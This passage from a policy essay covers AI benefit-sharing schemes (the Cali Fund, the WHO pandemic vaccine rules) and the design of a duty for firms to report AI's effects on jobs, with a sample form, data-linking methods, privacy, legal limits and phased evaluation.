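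Dennis and colleagues take this danger seriously. A powerful country could offer cheap access, wait until hospitals and schools relied on it, and then threaten to withdraw it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think sharing is likely to reinforce the power of the United States and China, because both can use it to win allies. They suggest that countries with large markets, such as India, could bargain for better terms. Sharing schemes may also be unnecessary. People in most countries can already download capable models, and prices have fallen quickly, but neither helps anyone without a computer or a reliable connection.

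### Genetic data and pandemic vaccines

Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that earlier attempts at international benefit sharing have rarely reduced inequalities of power. Two recent schemes have clearer payment rules than any proposal for AI.

The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025 under the United Nations biodiversity convention, collects money from companies that profit from genetic sequence data. Researchers often obtain these sequences from plants, animals and microbes in poorer countries and put them in free databases, where drug and cosmetics companies can use them. Companies in the listed industries, which include AI services related to genetic data, should pay 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue if they exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local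 communities.

The rule avoids an attribution problem. A drug company may use thousands of sequences to develop one medicine, and nobody could say how much each contributed. The fund charges a flat rate, so the company's ordinary accounts are enough to calculate the payment. However, companies can pay less by choosing whether to pay on profit or revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million on its profit or $10 million on its revenue. A company that made a loss could choose profit and pay nothing.

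The greater weakness is that payment is voluntary unless a country makes it compulsory. The first contribution was $1,000 from a British start-up, TierraViva AI, in late 2025. Large companies evidently needed more than a clear formula and a worthy cause to pay promptly.

The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, provides for sharing products instead of money. Countries would supply samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and during a pandemic emergency participating manufacturers would set aside vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO to distribute according to need. The target is 20% of output as it is produced, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices.

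The agreement left the details to an annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the treaty until the annex is adopted, so the system has not yet delivered any doses. An older WHO scheme for influenza has raised some money. Since 2012, companies that use the WHO's flu-monitoring network have contributed to its costs, with a combined target of about $28 million a year. They have a strong reason to pay because they need the network's virus samples to make their products. By contrast, users of the genetic databases can download the sequences whether or not they pay the Cali Fund.

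An international AI fund might also lack American support. The United States never ratified the biodiversity convention, and it left the WHO in January 2026. Many of the leading AI developers are based there, so without its support the fund would depend largely on voluntary payments by American companies.

### Which figures each mechanism needs

The table separates the figures that set a payment from those that show who received it.

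| Mechanism | What sets the payment | Are ordinary accounts enough to set it? | What would show who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not yet decided | Depends on the rule | Payment records, if it pays citizens directly |
| Sanders's bill | AI revenue above $200 million, then half the shares | Only if the AI business has separate accounts | Payment and spending records, which the bill does not require anyone to publish |
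| Voluntary stakes | Negotiation | Yes | Records of the savings accounts or fund |
| South Korea's dividend | Tax revenue above a baseline | No, it also needs a fixed baseline and AI's share of the revenue | Separate records for each programme |
| Tax on energy or tokens | Amount used | No, but meters and usage logs are | Depends on how the government spends it |
| Alaska's dividend | The fund's income, then a political decision | Yes | Applications and payment records |
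| Cheaper access abroad | Price, discount and number of users | No | Use by income group and region |
| Cali Fund | Profit or revenue | Yes | Reports from governments and communities |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Doses produced | No, it needs production counts | Delivery records by country, and then by clinic |

Most of these payments don't require anyone to work out how much of a company's profit AI caused. Sanders's bill comes closest to requiring this, because large companies often combine AI with other products. It would address this by making them split off their AI businesses within 90 days, which would be extremely difficult for a company such as Alphabet that uses AI throughout its business.

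The bill also asks large buyers of AI to report to the tax office how much they spent and who they bought it from. The summary gives a threshold of $25 million a year, but the bill itself ties the threshold to a tax-code figure that rises with inflation. These reports would help catch a chip maker that understated its sales to a few data centre companies, but not a chatbot company that earned $500 million from small subscriptions, because none of its customers would have to report. Researchers could also use the reports to compare jobs and wages at the heaviest buyers of AI with those at similar firms, if the tax office let them link the reports to payroll records.

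Payment records are most useful when they include each recipient's income and location. Alaska can show that it paid a dividend to a particular person, but the Cali Fund's accounts could show a transfer to a government without showing whether an Indigenous community received the money. Sanders's commission would have to publish a quarterly record of how it voted its shares, but nobody would have to publish how the money was divided among income groups or regions.

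Even complete payment records would not show whether the money had reached the people who lost out because of AI. A universal dividend of $1,000 would give one of the insurer's displaced claims handlers the same amount as an engineer whose pay had gone up. The claims handler lost $15,000 in the first year, so the dividend would cover about a fifteenth of the loss. To compensate displaced workers in proportion to their losses, a government would have to identify them and estimate what they would have earned without the AI.

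## Designing a reporting duty and checking that it works

To identify the people who lose from AI and estimate their losses, a government needs figures from firms or from its own tax and payroll records. Early choices in designing a duty to supply those figures limit the later ones.

### Start with the decision

The design should start with a decision that someone will make using the figures. A workforce board that wants to offer training needs to know within weeks the site, the jobs and the date, but can manage with rough numbers. A finance ministry setting a budget for displaced workers needs a reliable national total, but no company names. A union needs figures for one employer before pay talks start. If a figure triggers a payment, an auditor must be able to confirm it.

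One report is unlikely to serve all of these well. A simple way to test whether an item is needed is to write down two possible values for it and what the official would do in each case. If a labour ministry would spend the same on training whether AI had removed 5,000 junior posts or 50,000, it doesn't need to ask for that number.

### Who files, and above what size

A deployer knows its own staffing plans, wages and prices, while a developer knows how much AI it sells but rarely what happened to the buyer's staff. If a statistics agency can get what it needs from existing records, neither has to fill in a new form.

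Most reporting duties exempt small firms, usually based on number of employees. This works badly for AI because a company with 1,050 employees that replaces 100 of them with AI would fall below a threshold of 1,000 in the year when it has the most to report. The law could instead use the average headcount over the previous three years, or it could add a threshold for revenue or AI spending and require a report from any firm that exceeds either that threshold or the headcount one.

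*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends, for a similar reason, that laws on AI models set separate thresholds for development cost and computing power. A developer can reduce the computing power by paying people to write training data, or reduce the cost by generating the data with a computer, so the law should cover any model that passes either threshold. The paper also recommends that regulators update the thresholds regularly.

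An agency could keep firms below the threshold in the national totals at little cost by sending the form to a random one in 50 of them each year.

### Defining an AI effect

The form should avoid the vague wording of the US job-reporting laws. It could ask the insurer how many of last year's claims-handling posts would still exist without its AI system. A separate question should cover posts the insurer planned but never created. The insurer should answer both questions with a range.

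The form also has to specify which software counts. A list of AI products, updated every year, leaves less room for argument than a general definition, but firms would need a separate line for systems they built themselves.

### A sample form

The form below would go to deployers once a year. A measured item comes directly from a record. An estimated item depends on a baseline or a sample, so the firm gives a range and explains its method. A judged item is a manager's opinion. The answers are those of the hypothetical insurer, with some invented details added.

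| | Item | Type | Insurer's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI systems in use, with supplier and start date | Measured | One, for claims, since January | Contracts |
| 2 | Spending on AI | Measured | $0.8 million | Invoices |
| 3 | Employees at the start and end of the year, by job and age group | Measured | 333 and 293 in total | Payroll |
| 4 | People under 26 hired last year and this year | Measured | 14 and 5 | Payroll |
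| 5 | Hours worked by agency staff and contractors | Measured | 9,000 in both years | Invoices |
| 6 | Change in total pay, and in the pay of staff who stayed | Measured | Down $2.2 million, up $0.2 million | Payroll |
| 7 | Change in prices for the same products | Measured | Premiums down $0.6 million in total | Price records |
| 8 | Lost posts that would have remained without AI | Estimated | 20 to 40 | Earlier staffing plans |
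| 9 | Planned posts not created because of AI | Estimated | 0 to 5 | Hiring budgets |
| 10 | Customers' time saved | Estimated | 40,000 to 60,000 hours | Sample of claims |
| 11 | Main reasons for the change in posts | Judged | AI, then fewer claims | Board papers |
| 12 | Main use of the savings | Judged | Lower premiums | Accounts |

The firm must answer every item and may write "don't know" only for items 8 to 12. For item 10, the firm reports hours instead of dollars so that the agency can apply the same hourly value to every firm.

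The insurer's last answer shows why a report should include measured items alongside judged ones. Its managers say they used the savings mainly to lower premiums, but if the AI accounted for all 40 posts, the insurer kept $0.8 million and gave customers $0.6 million.

Casper and colleagues propose a rule for estimates of computing costs that is similar to the form's rule for items 8 to 10. They would let developers use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, but require them to justify each one in an itemised report that an auditor can check. As a warning, they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of a stronger model that had helped to train it.

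### Who sees the figures, who checks them and what follows

Earlier disclosure laws suggest that publicity can change what firms do, though often in unintended ways. A reasonable compromise is to publish the measured items for each large firm, but the estimated and judged items only as totals across firms. Managers can choose the low end of an estimated range more easily than they can change a payroll record, and they will be more tempted to do so if the number appears next to the company's name.

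The authority can compare items 3, 4 and 6 with payroll tax records automatically. Auditors would have to check the estimates by reading staffing plans and confirming that the firm followed its stated method. They could do this for only a random sample of firms if the fine for false figures were large enough to deter lying. Suppose a false figure would spare a firm bad publicity that would cost it $100,000, and auditors examine 5% of filings and catch every false figure in them. The fine would have to exceed $2 million to make lying unprofitable.

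The response to a false report should differ from the response to an accurate one that shows harm to workers. A firm should pay a fine if it knowingly files wrong payroll numbers, but not if an honest estimate turns out to be too low, provided it kept its working papers. If an accurate report shows harm, the town might get training money, or the employer might have to explain its plans to its staff. Taxing a firm for each job it reports replacing with AI would give it a strong incentive to report none.

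Some governments avoid penalties altogether. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Japan's 2025 AI law, which relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure. Given New York's empty returns, there is little reason to expect a similar approach in Japan to produce candid answers about job losses.

### Three ways to collect the figures

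Deployers can report on themselves, using a form like the one above. Only they can disclose the plans they dropped and the reasons behind a decision. But they also have the most to gain from choosing a baseline that suits them, and thousands of firms would each have to work out their own estimates.

Developers' usage reports would come from far fewer companies. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) list information that governments could request, including how much AI is used in each industry and region and what people use it for, such as screening job applications. They want governments to link this information to data on employment and incomes, since usage data alone doesn't show the consequences of that use.

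Developers lack much of this information. Stein and colleagues distinguish the developer of a model from the host, which runs it on its servers, and from the application developer, which builds a product on it. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. But suppose the insurer buys its claims system from a software company that runs Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's servers. Anthropic might see only Amazon's total, and Amazon might know only that its customer is a software company. If both report the use, it is counted twice, and neither assigns it to insurance. The reports would also leave out a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

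*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report information for safety purposes. They would tell governments where people use their models, for which tasks and how that use is changing. Other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive usage figures. The government body receiving the reports would need secure systems, technical skill, independence, and the power and resources to act. A labour ministry may lack the technical skill, and a statistics agency usually cannot act against a particular firm.

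The third approach has a statistics agency link usage data to payroll and tax records:

1. Developers, hosts and large software sellers send the agency their business customers' tax numbers and yearly AI spending.
2. The agency matches these to payroll and tax records, then replaces the tax numbers with random codes.
3. Researchers in a secure facility compare firms that started using AI at different times with similar firms that had not started.
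4. The agency publishes totals by industry, region and pay level, after checking that they don't identify anyone.

Some of the legal powers already exist. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to supply data, and payment companies already send the office aggregated figures, as Stein and colleagues point out.

Linked records can show what happened to people after they left a firm, and they don't depend on a manager's opinion. But firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway, and tax records can arrive more than a year late. The result is also distorted if AI customers are missing from the records, because the agency may count them as non-users. For example, if AI reduces junior hiring by 10% and a fifth of the firms in the comparison group use AI without the agency's knowledge, hiring in that group falls by 2%, and the agency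 would estimate the effect at only about 8%.

The table shows what each approach would reveal about the insurer.

| What happened | Deployer's report | Developer's usage report | Linked records |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cut 40 posts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Some would have gone anyway | Manager's estimate | No | Average for similar firms |
| It paid a $0.8 million licence fee | Yes | Only if it bought directly | Yes, if the seller reports |
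| It cut premiums | Yes | No | Only as lower revenue |
| It raised the pay of remaining staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Displaced staff found other work | No | No | Yes |
| Customers saved time | Rough estimate | No | No |

Linked records are the best of the three options for measuring AI's effect on jobs and pay. The agency would bear most of the cost, and firms would have little chance to make themselves look good. The agency would still need a short deployer form to cover prices and abandoned hiring plans, and a customer survey to measure the time customers save. A country that doesn't legally allow the linking could begin with the deployer form and voluntary figures from developers, though the companies most willing to volunteer may not be typical.

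### Privacy and trade secrets

Calculating who gains from AI rarely requires reading people's conversations with it. The agency needs to know that the insurer spent $0.8 million, not what the insurer's staff typed. Where researchers do need conversations, Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate them or removing personal details first. People who agree to donate may use AI differently from those who refuse.

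Totals can also reveal a single firm's figures. If a county has two insurers and the agency publishes their combined AI spending, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Agencies usually withhold totals based on only a few firms, or on one very large firm and several small ones. They may also have to withhold a second figure so that nobody can calculate the first from the county total.

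Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each published number. If one person can change a count by at most 1, a common version adds noise with an average size of 1/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives more protection. With *ε* at 0.5, the average error is 2, which hardly matters in a count of 10,000 displaced workers but makes a count of five unreliable. Hiding a whole firm's contribution takes much more noise, because a firm can change the count by hundreds.

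Developers may object that usage figures by industry would show competitors where demand is unmet. Stein and colleagues agree that this information is sensitive, but note that publishing some of it could also encourage useful competition. The agency could publish the figures by broad industry group, a year late. A firm with a good reason for secrecy should be able to keep a figure from the public for a fixed period, but not from the agency.

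### Frameworks that a duty could build on

The most detailed list of questions is in *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Its job impact assessment lists ten signs that an AI system may benefit workers and 18 signs that it may harm them. The assessor checks every sign, records which groups would gain or lose, and repeats the exercise for suppliers, competitors and customers. One warning sign is that a system eliminates more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance. The Partnership also asks developers and deployers to commit publicly to disclosing severe risks to jobs, and asks deployers to share productivity gains with their workers.

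The guidelines reject the idea of a "net benefit", in which one group's gain makes up for another's loss. The insurer's total gain of $2.3 million would not excuse it from helping the 40 people it laid off. The guidelines do suggest calculating how much consumers gain for each job lost. The insurer's customers gain $1.6 million a year, or $40,000 for each job lost.

The assessment has a serious weakness as a basis for a legal duty. An assessor has to mark a sign as present unless its likelihood is zero, so a cautious firm would mark nearly all of them for almost any system. The results would do little to help a regulator choose which firms to examine. The Partnership on AI also says the AI community has no established practice for assessing effects on inequality or job quality, so firms would have few worked examples to follow.

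Klinova and Bell go further in *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry* and propose regulation. AI companies would have to measure and disclose how many jobs exist or have disappeared because of them, and how many have become better or worse. Regulators could then reward AI that complements workers and tax AI that mainly cuts labour costs. Klinova and Bell expect companies to respond by setting targets and adjusting their planned products to meet them.

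Many of the affected jobs are at other firms, which makes them hard to count. The framework in *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), by Klinova and the economist Anton Korinek, counts the labour demand that an AI system creates and displaces, including demand that arises because higher productivity makes people richer. If the insurer's customers spend their $0.6 million premium saving elsewhere, and each $100,000 of spending supports one job, they support six jobs that neither the insurer nor its developer could identify. On a conference poster, Klinova and Korinek acknowledge that such assessments are difficult because several effects interact. A Partnership on AI employee, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also concedes that it is hard to find reliable ways to tell labour-saving AI from AI that complements workers. A target or tax based on the net number of jobs would therefore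 depend mostly on an economic model's assumptions.

The Taskforce on Inequality and Social-related Financial Disclosures (TISFD) is writing a framework for reporting how companies affect people. It released a first draft in May 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Another T[Fill in the Blank]FD Framework in the Works for People*. The draft contains 12 recommendations on governance, strategy, managing impacts and risks, and metrics and targets, but it doesn't yet specify any metrics. The final version is due in late 2027. In *Public Comments on the TISFD Framework Beta Version 0.1* (2026), the Tomo Suzuki Research Institute urged the taskforce to start from a "Distribution Statement" that shows how a company divides its value added. That would give readers a common set of figures, but like other value added statements, it wouldn't show the effects on customers and displaced staff.

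EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on reporting standards, found the draft broadly compatible with EU rules. But its *Assessment of the TISFD Beta Framework v0.1* (2026) criticised the draft's causal reasoning and asked for stronger evidence that inequality is among the most significant risks to the financial system. It also noted that the draft does not explicitly require companies to report how they remedy harm.

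The EU's sustainability reporting rules have legal force, but they now cover far fewer companies. They used to apply to listed companies and to any company that met two of three tests: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover and 250 employees (Eubelius, *Omnibus I package*, 2026). A company now has to exceed both €450 million in turnover and 1,000 employees (Linklaters, *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU*, 2026). A large company could therefore fall outside the rules by replacing enough staff with AI, however high its turnover.

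The companies still covered have less to report. Mayer Brown's *European Commission adopts revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026) puts the cut at more than 60% of compulsory items and more than 70% of all items. For example, companies must still publish their unadjusted gender pay gap but no longer the adjusted one, according to Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards*. On the sample form, the adjusted gap would count as an estimated item and the unadjusted gap as a measured one. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected by the September deadline, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026), and companies must use the new standards from the 2027 financial year.

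Three rules would limit the value of these standards for AI. Companies report only what they consider material, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) now requires them, with some exceptions, to leave out everything else. A company that considered its AI layoffs immaterial would therefore not report them. It could also omit information if disclosure would seriously harm its commercial position. Suppliers with fewer than 1,000 employees can refuse requests for information beyond a short voluntary standard, so a large company may not learn how AI has affected its contractors' staff. A legislator could borrow the EU's definitions and arrangements for outside checks, but would have to make a few AI items compulsory for every company covered.

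### How a duty fails, and how to tell

A reporting duty can fail even when every firm files on time. The table lists some common failures and, for each, the sign of it and an innocent explanation to rule out.

| Failure | Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty returns | Firms that spend heavily on AI report no effect on posts | The AI added to people's work without replacing it |
| Staying below the threshold | Unusually many firms just under it and few just over | Another law uses the same threshold |
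| Moving work to contractors | Payroll falls while bills from staffing agencies rise | A temporary project |
| Improving the figure only | The reported figure improves, but pay and prices in other records do not | The outcome takes longer to appear |

Bunching below a threshold is the easiest form of avoidance to test for. Suppose about 400 firms usually have 240 to 249 employees, and another 400 have 250 to 259. After a duty begins at 250 employees, the numbers become 460 and 340. Chance would typically move each number by about 20, so a shift of 60 in both is strong evidence that some firms are avoiding the duty. The agency should check whether those firms stopped hiring, split into smaller companies or just reported a lower number.

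A firm can also improve a ratio without helping anyone. The Partnership on AI treats a rise or fall in workers' share of revenue as a very strong signal of whether an AI system advances shared prosperity. It excludes top executives' pay, so a firm can't raise the share by paying them more. At the insurer, workers' share of revenue after claims fell from 50% to 45% when it deployed the AI. If the insurer then moved a business with $4 million of revenue and almost no staff into a separate company, its reported share would return to 50% without any change in pay. Requiring one report for the whole corporate group prevents this.

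### The case against a mandate

Opponents can point to the cost. EFRAG estimated that its draft of the EU cuts would save companies €3.7 billion over five years, or 34% of their reporting costs, which implies that the old rules would have cost them about €11 billion. Because the benefits to readers are hard to quantify, EFRAG described them mainly in words. The sample form has 12 items and draws mostly on records that a large firm already keeps, so it would cost a small fraction of what a full sustainability report does. But the estimates in items 8 to 10 would take managers' time every year, and a government should drop those items if nobody uses the answers.

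The objection about false precision is harder to answer. A ministry that adds up thousands of guesses may announce that AI eliminated 48,312 jobs, and people will repeat the number as a fact. Publishing ranges and separating measured items from estimates both help, but journalists and politicians may still quote the midpoint. Still, people already quote layoff counts based on employers' announcements, which are less reliable than a documented range, and an official figure is worth having if it is clearly better than those counts.

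Critics also argue that official surveys would work better than public reports from each firm, and they are probably right when it comes to measuring AI's overall effect on jobs. Developers are unlikely to hand over their customer lists in a voluntary survey, but governments such as Britain's can make a survey compulsory. Requiring each firm to file a public report is justified only for informing decisions about that firm or its workers, because a confidential survey can't inform those decisions.

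### What US law lets a government make companies say

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. The most relevant warning comes from a minerals rule that the SEC issued in 2012 under the Dodd-Frank Act. It required companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to investigate whether the minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, where armed groups were profiting from mines. A company that could not show that a product was free of such minerals had to state in a filing and on its website that the product had not been found to be "DRC conflict free".

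The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the compulsory statement in 2014. It did so again, by two votes to one, after a rehearing in 2015. Courts usually let governments require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising. The majority held that this leniency did not extend to the conflict minerals statement, because the statement was not advertising and implied moral blame for a war. It added that the government had offered only speculation that the statement would reduce the fighting. The court left the rest of the rule in place, so companies still had to investigate and file reports.

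A duty to report AI spending and staff numbers should be fairly safe from legal challenge, because an auditor can check these facts. Making a company announce that "AI destroyed 40 jobs" is riskier, because the cause may be disputed. A compulsory label such as "not worker-friendly" would be riskier still. California's requirement that employers head some layoff notices as a technology displacement could also be challenged, although an employer uses the heading only after deciding that technology was a substantial cause.

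Other courts have distinguished facts from opinions. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. The judges thought this requirement probably forced the companies to express views on controversial subjects.

Designers can reduce the legal risk by having the government, rather than the company, publish the figures. In a 1988 case about charity fundraising, the Supreme Court suggested that a state could publish fundraisers' financial filings itself instead of making them recite the figures to donors. For AI, a company would file its payroll and spending data, and the agency would publish any conclusion about what caused job losses. Evidence that the duty achieves its purpose would also reduce the risk, because the lack of such evidence counted against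 the conflict minerals statement.

### Phasing in the duty to measure its effect

Phasing in the duty would give researchers the comparison group that Brazil's value added statements lacked. If the duty will eventually cover all firms with at least 250 employees, the government could begin with those that have 1,000 or more. Researchers could then compare firms just above and just below the 1,000-employee threshold.

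A lottery would give a more reliable answer. Half of the firms with 250 to 999 employees, drawn at random, would start now and the other half two years later. Apart from chance, the two halves should differ only in whether they have to report. If each half has *n* firms, and *s* is the standard deviation across firms of the change in the outcome, the standard error of the estimated effect is:

*s* × √(2/*n*)

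A study has a good chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times as large as the standard error of its estimate. If the change in junior hiring has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 400 firms in each half would be enough to detect an effect of about 4 points. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take 1,600 firms in each half.

Researchers should take the outcomes from payroll and tax records, because the firms that start later won't have filed any reports yet. They should also publish their choice of outcomes before the first reports arrive, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best. Even if a lottery decides which firms start first, the comparison could understate the effect, because firms in the later half may copy their competitors' pay rises or change early in anticipation of having to report.

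The agency should check separately whether the figures are accurate and whether they change anything. It can test accuracy by comparing a sample of returns with payroll records and staffing plans, and by sending different versions of a question to randomly chosen firms. To track the figures' effect, it should record the decisions in which officials used each item. The law could end the duty after five years unless the legislature renews it, which would give the agency a deadline for producing this evidence.

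The EU could use its cuts to sustainability reporting requirements to study the effects of reporting. Some companies with between 500 and 1,000 employees have already published reports under the old rules and will no longer have to. Researchers could compare their pay and hiring with those of slightly larger companies that still report. This comparison will be less informative from 2026, when companies still covered can choose between the old standards and the new, shorter ones, because those that choose the shorter ones may differ from the rest in other ways.
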